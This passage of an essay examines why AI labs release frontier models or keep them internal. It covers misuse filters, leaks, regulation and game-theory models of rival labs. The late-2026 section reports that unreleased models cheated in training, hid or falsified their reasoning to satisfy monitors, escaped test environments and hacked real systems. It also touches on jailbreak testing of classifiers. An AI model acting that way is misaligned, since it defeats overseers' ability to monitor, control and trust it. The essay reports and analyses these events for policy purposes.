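The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model, or to sell it only to selected customers. Epoch AI lists restricted access among the main limits on distillation, because rivals must be able to use a model to collect its answers.

### Leaks through staff and theft

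Even a lab that sells nothing can lose its secrets. Researchers talk to friends at other companies and change jobs, and they share what they know about which methods worked and which failed. This knowledge can be more useful to a rival than a model's answers, which don't reveal how the lab trained it. Employees can also steal secrets. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

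Leaks weaken the case for keeping a model internal, because the leader gives up sales to protect a lead it loses anyway. Suppose leaks alone bring rivals to 115 in the two-period example, while a full release still brings them to 120. With equal periods, a full release still earns 40. Releasing the weaker version earns 10 and then 15, or 25 in all, and keeping the model internal earns 15.

It would be worse if someone stole the model file, as happens with the leader's Agent-2 in AI 2027. Rivals would reach 130 whatever the leader had released, so the leader would earn nothing in the second period. It would have earned 30 if it had released the full model, 10 if it had released the weaker version and nothing if it had kept the model internal.

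A lab can reduce these losses by letting fewer employees use the model or learn how it works. But this also makes the model less useful for the lab's own research, which was one reason to keep it internal.

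## Models held back for safety reasons

Customers can also use a strong model to do harm. If criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers, the victims may sue the lab, and other customers may stop trusting it. These costs can make the loss from release, *L*, exceed the profit from sales, *S*, even if rivals learn nothing from the model.

### How misuse changes the payoff

The expected harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a lab could sell a model to 10 million people for a profit of $2 billion a year, and one user in a million would carry out a serious attack with it each year. If each of those ten attacks costs the lab $300 million in damages and lost business, *L* is $3 billion a year, and the lab loses $1 billion a year by releasing the model. Giving it only to 50 carefully chosen organisations would remove almost all of *L*, but also almost all of the profit.

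The lab could instead spend three months building filters that stop 90% of attacks. The filters also block some honest work, which reduces profit by 5%. Over the remaining nine months of the year, the lab earns about $1.43 billion and the attacks that get through cost it $225 million on average, leaving a net gain of $1.2 billion.

A more dangerous model needs better filters. If each attack with the next model would cost the lab $3 billion, then with the same filters the lab would lose $2.25 billion in nine months, which is more than the profit. The lab would have to stop about 94% of attacks for the release to be profitable. It can therefore make sense to sell one model and hold back the next, even if the filters are as good as before.

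No lab knows these numbers. Attackers may also be among the first to sign up, which would make a small release riskier than the example suggests. The lab also bears only part of the harm, and its share depends partly on the law. If each attack cost its victims $2 billion and the lab $300 million, a lab that considered only its own finances would release too early. The same lab might release too late if honest users gained far more from the model than they paid for it.

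### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced this choice in spring 2026. Its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's own developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also wrote, without human help, many exploits, which are programs attackers use to take advantage of such flaws.

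On April 7, Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It cited the large increase in capabilities, though its own safety policy did not require the restriction. Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received access at the launch, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

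In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasted the case for restricting Mythos Preview with the vaguer worries that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2, arguing that a general release would have let anyone with a credit card attack almost all the software on Earth. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence was more measured, finding a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That still supports the restriction, since a flaw does little damage until someone can exploit it.

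Anthropic described the restriction as temporary for models of this class. It wanted to sell them widely once it had filters that could block the most dangerous answers, and planned to try those filters first on a less capable model.

### Fable 5 and the cost of safeguards

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told.

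Anthropic reported that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on its tests of offensive hacking, though those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way past the safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

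The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affected some customers much more. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so biologists mostly couldn't use the model they were paying for in their own field. Anthropic chose to release the model sooner with filters that blocked too much, rather than wait until the filters were more precise. Its head of product management for research described this choice as "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

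Anthropic also required businesses to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers objected to this and to the number of refusals. By early September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards and had introduced a way to monitor business use without storing the data. Commercial pressure can therefore loosen safeguards after a release as well as speed up the release. It can also lead to better-designed safeguards, if the new monitoring works as well as the old.

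Restricted access continued after general release began. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to approved partners. In October, Anthropic opened a three-level access programme to which security professionals could apply. A lab that can distinguish between customers in this way can sell a dangerous ability only to those it approves, rather than withholding it entirely.

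### How wide release can improve safety

Project Glasswing was based on the idea that a model good at finding flaws can help defenders as much as attackers. But most defenders were not included. A small software company outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own code, and had to rely on the partners to find flaws in the other software it used.

In one test, Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. If attackers had such a model, organisations that took weeks to install a patch would be exposed for most of that time. This is a good reason to give defenders the model first, but also a reason not to make everyone else wait too long. Anthropic itself expected these abilities to spread soon, and once criminals can get a comparable model elsewhere, keeping Mythos from ordinary defenders no longer protects anyone.

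David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected to restrictions for another reason, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that limiting access to America's most advanced models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the global AI race. Broad access may well help American businesses, but that argument doesn't address what attackers could do with an unprotected model.

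Wide use also exposes faults that a lab's own staff missed. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* describes how Anthropic withdrew both models after a government order on June 12, three days after their release. Researchers at Amazon had identified a cybersecurity risk, and Anthropic added safeguards before Fable 5 returned on July 1. The episode supports outside scrutiny, but it also suggests that labs should not rely on a general release to get it, since attackers could have found the same weakness.

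Labs can get some outside scrutiny of a model without releasing it. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Such assessors can study models that customers never see, but there are few of them, and they can't try as many unusual tasks as millions of users do.

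### The labs' position in late 2026

The main fear about Mythos Preview in April was what customers would do with it. People who spoke to Mills in November about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI said many employees doubted that they could control the newest models at all. They said some models had learned to cheat in training to get a higher score, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

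Neither filtering customers' requests nor keeping the model internal does much about this danger. Unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), models from several companies escaped their test environments that summer, and some broke into real systems. When Mills asked about reserving models for internal use, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models.

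OpenAI now treats research, use by staff and release to customers as separate stages with separate controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A model that passes the first review but fails the second would stay internal, even if nobody had planned to keep it there. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* addressed an earlier stage, arguing that labs should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it.

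On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company's pause in general releases will last until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were not good enough for more capable models, the same problem as in the earlier example. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

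Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require every lab to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

### Caution or a convenient excuse

Anthropic's restrictions also served its business. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5 did later, so fewer customers would have paid for it. Even in June, Anthropic was short of capacity and planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks. It might have struggled to supply everyone in April. If so, the restriction cost it less revenue than it appears.

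Some safeguards have two purposes. Fable 5's classifiers block distillation. Anthropic justifies this by the danger that someone will release a copy without safeguards, but it also makes it harder for competitors to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

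Even a lab that sincerely holds back its best model for safety reasons gains power by choosing who may use it. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls it uncomfortable that a private company has so much control over such an important technology, but also points to problems with the alternatives, such as a government forcing a company to sell to its competitors.

Other evidence is hard to explain if Anthropic wanted to keep an advantage. Google and Microsoft, which both build competing models, were among the first companies to get Mythos Preview. Both have invested in Anthropic, so they are not ordinary rivals, but a lab trying to keep its best tools to itself would have left them out. It also would not have sold a model of the same class to the public nine weeks later.

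Anthropic has lost business through caution before. It trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in early 2022, and later said it had held Claude back to do safety research. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, rumours of the project reached OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in mid-November, and he told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. The result was ChatGPT, so the public got a chatbot that year despite Anthropic's caution, and Anthropic gave up the chance to be first.

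Amodei wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepted this only in part. He wrote that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Employees who spoke to Mills mostly feared that executives would put profit before safety, not that they would hoard models.

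A lab can fear both misuse and helping rivals. Either fear increases *L* and can lead the lab to withhold the same model, so its decision about public release reveals little about its reasons.

### A test of sincerity

How the lab uses the model internally is more revealing. A lab that withholds a model to gain an advantage would use it as much as possible itself, whereas a lab that fears the model would limit its own use too, provided that the danger also exists inside the company. The table shows what to expect from a sincere lab.

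| Reason for holding the model back | What a sincere lab would do |
|---|---|
| **Customers might misuse it** | Keep using it, and release it once the filters are good enough |
| **Someone might steal it** | Let fewer employees and computers use it |
| **It might act against instructions** | Limit its own use, especially for AI research |

Mythos Preview mostly belongs in the first row. Anthropic's staff used it widely, often with less supervision than earlier models, but their use did not give criminals a hacking tool. Anthropic released Fable 5 soon after it had filters it trusted, which supports this placement. Anthropic took one precaution over its own use of Mythos Preview. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wider use by staff. This is weak evidence of caution,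 because a day's delay is a minor inconvenience to a lab.

OpenAI limited its own use more severely. Its August restrictions on Astra sharply reduced its researchers' work with models of that class. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking and that it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI would have had little reason to interrupt its own research if safety were only an excuse for holding models back.

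Anthropic's November measures also pass the test, but less clearly. The company delayed general releases and the internal deployment of one model. Nolan reports that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. These steps take time and people away from its research, but Anthropic has not published how long or how strictly it limited its own use of the model.

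The 14-day wait leaves Anthropic with most of its advantage. If a model takes 90 days to reach customers and Anthropic can use it for capabilities research after 14, it still has 76 days of research with a model nobody else can use. A 60-day wait would leave 30 days, and a 90-day wait would leave none.

Forecasters disagree with Amodei about how much the measures slow progress. Amodei called a six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it for every new model, delaying the full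 automation of AI research by about two weeks in Lifland's median estimate, compared with about two months for a wait of 60 to 90 days. These estimates rely on very uncertain inputs, but the six-week delay postpones only one training run, while the repeated wait would slow every later round of research.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered a wait of 14 days per model generation, or 84 days over six generations, hopelessly inadequate. Häggström also objected that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait unless competitors did the same. That condition is consistent with sincere caution, since a lab that waits alone may let a less careful one take the lead, but a lab that wanted to look cautious without giving up its position would propose the same condition.

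The test can wrongly count against a careful lab, which may need its strongest model to build better filters or look for flaws in its own security. Anthropic's waiting period allows for this by covering only research meant to make models more capable. Outsiders also need a way to check what the lab does internally, which embedded assessors could provide if they are free to publish their findings. The best evidence about Anthropic's current pause would be a record of when the company resumed full internal use of the model and which filters were still holding back its release to customers.

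## Laws that apply when a model is released

Anthropic could end its voluntary pause at any time. Laws are more binding, but many apply only once a company puts a product on the market. If a lab has to test a model, publish reports about it and accept liability for its faults only when it releases the model, release becomes more expensive but internal use does not. A law meant to improve safety can therefore encourage labs to keep models internal.

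### How a law can change the choice

Suppose again that a model is worth $3 billion a year to a lab's own research, and that the profit from sales, *S*, would be $2 billion. Without any law, the loss from release, *L*, would be $1.8 billion. A new law would cost the lab $300 million in testing, paperwork and expected lawsuits. The table shows the lab's result for the year in billions of dollars.

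| | Keeps the model internal | Uses it internally and releases it |
|---|---|---|
| **No law** | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| **Law applies from release** | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| **Law applies from first internal use** | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Without the law, the lab earns $200 million more by releasing the model. If the law applies from release, the lab earns $100 million more by keeping the model internal. If the same duties begin with internal use, the lab pays their $300 million cost either way, so it again earns $200 million more by releasing the model.

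The law changes the decision only because *S* and *L* are close. If *L* were $1 billion, the lab would release the model in all three cases. Delay can matter as much as paperwork, since a required month of testing before release would cost this lab about $170 million in profit.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models "before release". On its own, this requirement would give labs more reason to keep their models internal. But Microsoft also wants legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous capabilities, which could apply to internal models too.

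### The rules in December 2026

| | Legally binding? | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Yes | Mostly not, though some cases are arguable |
| **EU code of practice** | No | Partly, for models the lab means to sell |
| **California's SB 53** | Yes | Yes, through the lab's own safety framework and reports to the state |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | From January 1, 2027 | Probably, much as in California |
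| **White House Accord** | No | Yes, in general terms |

The EU AI Act is the law most closely tied to release. It imposes duties on companies "placing on the market" a general-purpose AI model, a term Article 3 defines as the "first making available" of the model in the EU. Makers of the most capable models must then evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On a plain reading, a lab that trains a model in California and uses it only there has no duties under the Act.

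A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction exempts a lab's own model when the lab uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the Act does cover some internal uses. If a lab distils a large internal model into a smaller one that it sells in Europe, the large model was arguably essential to the product. The connection is weaker if researchers only used the large model to write some of the training code.

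American law is similarly ambiguous. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the EU and the United States, and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly included internal use. A regulator could argue for a broad reading, but a lab that expects to defeat that argument will still treat internal use as carrying fewer legal obligations than release.

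Labs can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to assess risks during development as well as before release, and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the code explains how to meet the Act's duties, so little of it clearly applies to a model that the lab never intends to sell in Europe.

Fines under the Act for makers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. Instead of keeping its model internal, a lab worried about the Act could release it everywhere except Europe and lose only its European sales.

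The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, covers internal use more directly. It defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must explain how the company assesses risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services its findings on any "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" (quoted in Davis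 Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

These duties still let the company design its own framework and start using a model without the state's permission. If a lab finishes a stronger model every four months and reports every three months, the lab may be close to replacing a model by the time the state first learns of that model's risks.

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, so this duty applies only at release. The report could increase *L* because rivals can read it, whereas the EU requires similar disclosures to regulators. But the effect is probably small. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers would comply if they already publish the information in system cards, the safety documents that accompany many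 models.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) will take effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can cover models that are not on sale. The governor agreed to sign the original bill only if lawmakers brought it closer to California's. Both laws require similar safety frameworks, so New York's probably covers internal use in much the same way. Unlike California's law, New York's gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Davis Polk.

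The penalties are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts New York's maximum at $1 million for a first violation, down from $10 million in the original act, and $3 million for later ones. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1 million in less than eight minutes on average. Neither state's law is likely to push a leading lab to keep its strongest models internal, but their rules on internal use would not do much to discourage it either.

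There is no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is President Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board.

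The Accord covers training, so it applies even to models that no customer has used. The companies also promised that models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Several of the incidents that prompted this promise happened while labs were testing models. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "police yourselves" and said they referred only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

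### Liability without release

A lab can be sued over a model it has never released. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer break-ins and argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the models acted autonomously.

A lab that keeps a model internal therefore avoids lawsuits from dissatisfied customers and from the victims of customers who misuse the model, but it can still face claims from people harmed by its own agents. Those claims may grow as the lab gives the agents more work. In the earlier example, if $100 million of the $300 million legal cost came from lawsuits over the lab's own agents, the lab would pay that part whether or not it released the model. Release would then add only $200 million in legal costs, exactly enough to cancel the advantage of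 releasing it.

Duball also reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply. A lab can't reliably estimate the cost of either kind of claim, so it is uncertain how liability affects its decision whether to release a model.

### Proposals for earlier rules

METR concluded in January 2025 that testing before public release comes too late to address dangers that already exist inside a lab, such as theft. This kind of testing suits products that mainly endanger their users, like cars and toys. METR compared powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone uses them.

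Training is also harder to undo than release. A lab can withdraw a model from customers or stop its staff from using it, but once the model file exists, someone can steal it.

METR wanted labs to forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, and to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. It also called for better security and monitoring, published policies on how labs handle these risks, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It wanted to keep testing before release, which can still prevent harm by customers.

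METR argued for its proposals on safety grounds, but they would also weaken the legal reason for keeping models internal. A lab that had to test a model before using it widely would already have paid for much of the testing needed for release. Testing filters and other safeguards for customers would still add to the cost of releasing it.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, proposed more detailed controls. Before using a model internally, labs would check it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They would limit which employees could use it and for what, and set up a team and a board to supervise its use. They would also share information about its abilities and safeguards with selected government agencies and plan with governments for emergencies.

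Stix and colleagues took some of these ideas from rules on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which include limits on internal access and use. They also suggested that governments could offer labs energy and better security in return for information about internal models. If this help were worth $100 million to a lab and reporting cost $60 million, the lab would gain by reporting even if the law didn't require it. But the offer should also cover released models, or it would give labs another reason to keep models internal.

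In November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first is closest to a traditional product rule, since Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. Lawmakers could require testing and auditing to begin before or at release.

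Amodei's other three principles would apply before release. Embedded evaluators already study unreleased models, and pacing would slow the development of stronger ones. The speed limits would restrict how a lab uses a new model in its own research, and Amodei suggested they include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A lab would then gain less from keeping a model internal, because it couldn't immediately use the model to speed up its work.

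A waiting period for capabilities research could delay releases if it restricted only the model's maker. Suppose a lab could release a model after 45 days but could not use it for capabilities research until day 75. Rivals could buy access and use the model for their own research during those 30 days, so the lab would have a reason to postpone the release until day 75. To avoid this, the law would also have to restrict research with other companies' new models.

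### The cost and difficulty of checking internal use

Rules on internal use could burden ordinary research. If a full evaluation costs $5 million, a lab that trains 40 experimental models a year and releases three would spend $15 million a year testing only the released models, or $200 million testing all 40. Researchers would also have to wait for the results, even for small experiments that pose little danger.

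METR's "widespread internal usage" and California's "extensively internally" are meant to avoid this by exempting small experiments. But the number of employees using a model is a poor measure of risk when three researchers can use it to run thousands of agents. A threshold based on what the model is used for, such as AI research or work on the lab's security systems, would probably identify the risky cases better. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of this work counts.

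Compliance is harder to check for internal models than for released ones, because outsiders may not know that an internal model exists. Trump defended self-regulation partly by telling reporters that it was "very hard" for someone to come in and examine such complex models. If nobody can check compliance, a rule mainly burdens the labs that obey it. Publishing more information can also help thieves. METR acknowledged that transparency sometimes reduces security, and that keeping a model secret offers some protection. Confidential reports to a government agency reduce this risk, although the agency then has to protect them.

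*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, warns that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The report supports SB 53's approach of letting companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims, and says California will need a stronger evaluation system for those checks.

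These objections count more against detailed technical rules than against a duty to report internal use. The state can require a lab to report which of its models do AI research and what tests they have passed without understanding every experiment. But it needs some way to catch false reports. Embedded evaluators and employees are best placed to notice them because they can see which models the lab actually uses.

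## How one lab's release changes a rival's best choice

A rival's release can change a lab's decision about its own model. A lab that keeps its newest model internal loses more sales if customers can buy a better model from a rival than if every lab keeps its newest model internal. The profit from sales, *S*, and the loss from release, *L*, therefore depend partly on what other labs do.

### A game between two labs

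Two equally strong labs, A and B, have each finished a new model. Each can release its model or hold it, meaning keep it internal. The table gives their illustrative yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B releases | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | 5, 5 | 8, 2 |
| **A holds** | 2, 8 | 6, 6 |

If both labs release their strongest models, they compete on price and earn 5 each. If both hold them back, they keep selling their older models at higher prices and earn 6 each. If only one releases, it takes customers from the other and earns 8, while the other earns 2.

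Releasing is the dominant choice in the table, but the table leaves out research. Let *g* be the value of the extra research a lab can do if it holds its model. A lab can also use a released model for research, so *g* covers only the research that a release would prevent, for example because serving customers would use chips that researchers need. A lab that holds alone then earns 2 + *g*, and if both labs hold, each earns 6 + *g*.

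If B releases, A earns 5 by releasing and 2 + *g* by holding, so A should hold only if *g* is above 3. If B holds, A earns 8 by releasing and 6 + *g* by holding, so A should hold only if *g* is above 2. The same thresholds apply to B, so there are three cases.

| Research value of holding | Equilibrium | Each lab earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 2** | Both release | 5 |
| **Between 2 and 3** | Both release, or both hold | 5, or 6 + *g* |
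| **Above 3** | Both hold | 6 + *g* |

When *g* is below 2, both labs release even though each would earn more if both held. If *g* is 1, each lab earns 7 if both hold, but either could earn 8 by releasing alone.

When *g* is between 2 and 3, each lab wants to do what the other does, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold with probability *p*, A should hold when *p* is greater than 3 − *g*. If *g* is 2.8, a 25% chance that B will hold is enough for A to hold, but if *g* is 2.2, A needs to be more than 80% sure.

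This middle case assumes that holding costs a lab more in sales when its rival releases (3) than when its rival holds (2). The reverse could be true if being the only lab to release were profitable enough. If a lone releaser earned 10 instead of 8, then for *g* between 3 and 4 each lab would want to do the opposite of the other, so one would release and the other would hold.

### If holding only gives a lab a lead

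Faster research is useful in itself when it leads to better products. But a lab may value it mostly for the lead it gives over a rival. In that case, a lab that holds its model back gains *g* and its rival loses *g*.

| | B releases | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A releases** | 5, 5 | 8 − *g*, 2 + *g* |
| **A holds** | 2 + *g*, 8 − *g* | 6, 6 |

The thresholds stay the same. If B releases, A still compares 5 from releasing with 2 + *g* from holding, and holds if *g* is above 3. If B holds, A compares 8 − *g* with 6, and holds if *g* is above 2. But when both hold, their leads cancel out, so each earns 6 instead of 6 + *g*, which would be 10 if *g* were 4.

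Labs could even hold against their own interest. Suppose customers tire of the older models, so that two holders earn only 4 each. If *g* is above 4, each lab still holds whatever the other does, because releasing would let its rival pull ahead. They earn 4 each, when they could have earned 5 each if both had released.

### When one lab always releases

When there are more than two labs, one lab that always releases can change what the others do. Suppose there are five labs, one of which is an open-weight developer that publishes every model. A lab that holds its model loses 2 in sales if all four rivals hold too, and another 0.25 for each rival that releases. The research value of holding is 2.2 for lab A, 2.4 for lab B, 2.6 for lab C and 2.8 for lab D.

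| Labs releasing | Sales lost by holding | Next to release |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight developer** | 2.25 | A, with *g* of 2.2 |
| **Open-weight developer and A** | 2.50 | B, with *g* of 2.4 |
| **Open-weight developer, A and B** | 2.75 | C, with *g* of 2.6 |
| **Open-weight developer, A, B and C** | 3.00 | D, with *g* of 2.8 |

If the open-weight developer also held, each of the others would lose only 2 by holding, and all four could keep holding. But the chain of releases is easy to stop. If *g* were 2.3 for lab A, the open-weight developer's release would not lead it to release, and the other three would hold too. If instead customers all switched to the best model on sale, a holder might lose the full 3 after one rival's release, and all four labs would release at once.

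The open-weight model also has to be good enough to take customers. Moonshot AI is about three months behind the leading labs, so a leading lab could hold back its next model for about three months after its last release before Moonshot matched the model the lab already had on sale.

An open-weight developer may have reasons to release its models regardless of what its rivals do. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. In their economic model, each company chooses how open to make a model, and outside developers then choose which one to build on. The company uses what it learns from their work to improve its next model. Jamison and Yu estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, and concluded that companies chose openness mostly as an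 investment in future models.

The size of these future benefits is uncertain. Jamison and Yu assumed that companies chose the most profitable level of openness. They set the costs to fit the choices they observed, and attributed to the future most of what short-run income couldn't explain. To set the costs, they assumed each adopter brought in 2.5 units of short-run income, but they then estimated that the figure was only about 0.03. They reported that repeating the procedure with the lower figure gave unstable results.

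They also found that openness attracts fewer developers as models improve. On their quality scale of 0 to 1, openness increased adoption for the median model, which scored 0.17. The effect fell to zero at about 0.43 and was negative for the best model in the sample, which scored 0.575. A lab that always publishes its weights is therefore more likely to be a follower than the leader.

These results do not apply to selling access, because a lab that offers an API keeps control of the model and is paid for each use. Jamison and Yu left out competition between closed models such as Claude and GPT, so their finding that openness costs more than it immediately earns does not show whether an API is profitable. But an open release and an API can have the same effect on a rival deciding whether to keep its own model internal, because both can take its customers.

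Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, rate openness on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (fully open), with the sale of tightly controlled access just above 0. In their game, one company builds a general model and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular purpose. The two bargain over how to split the revenue, the builder chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. The better the original model, the more the builder prefers to keep it closed, because it can earn enough from subscriptions without the specialist's improvements.

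Qiu and colleagues also added a regulator to their game that penalises models below a certain level of openness. A small penalty makes no difference, because the builder pays it and keeps the model closed. If the penalty and the required level are both too high, the builder releases nothing. But the game's two companies are supplier and customer, not rivals, and an unreleased model has no research value to its builder. The game can therefore help explain why labs sell access to their best models instead of publishing the weights, but it doesn't explain why they would keep those models internal.

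### A leader and a follower

Real labs are rarely equal. Suppose the leader already sells an older model that is better than the follower's new one. The leader then loses little by holding its next model, perhaps 0.5, whatever the follower does. The follower has nothing else that customers want, so it loses 2 or 3 by holding. If *g* is 1 for both, the leader holds and the follower releases. In practice *g* is probably lower for the follower, since a weaker model helps less with research.

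The leader holds back its best model until the follower releases something better than the leader's public model. The leader then loses 3 by holding, so it releases too. Its new release only has to be better than the follower's, so it could be a smaller version of the leader's best model, like Agent-3-mini in AI 2027. The leader would tend to release soon after a rival caught up.

That would look like the competition Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, described in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes him as saying there were at least five frontier labs and that every week one lab's model overtook another's on some benchmark. But labs would also overtake each other if they released every model as soon as it was ready, so the pattern alone is not evidence that the leader was holding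 anything back.

### Repeated releases and what rivals can see

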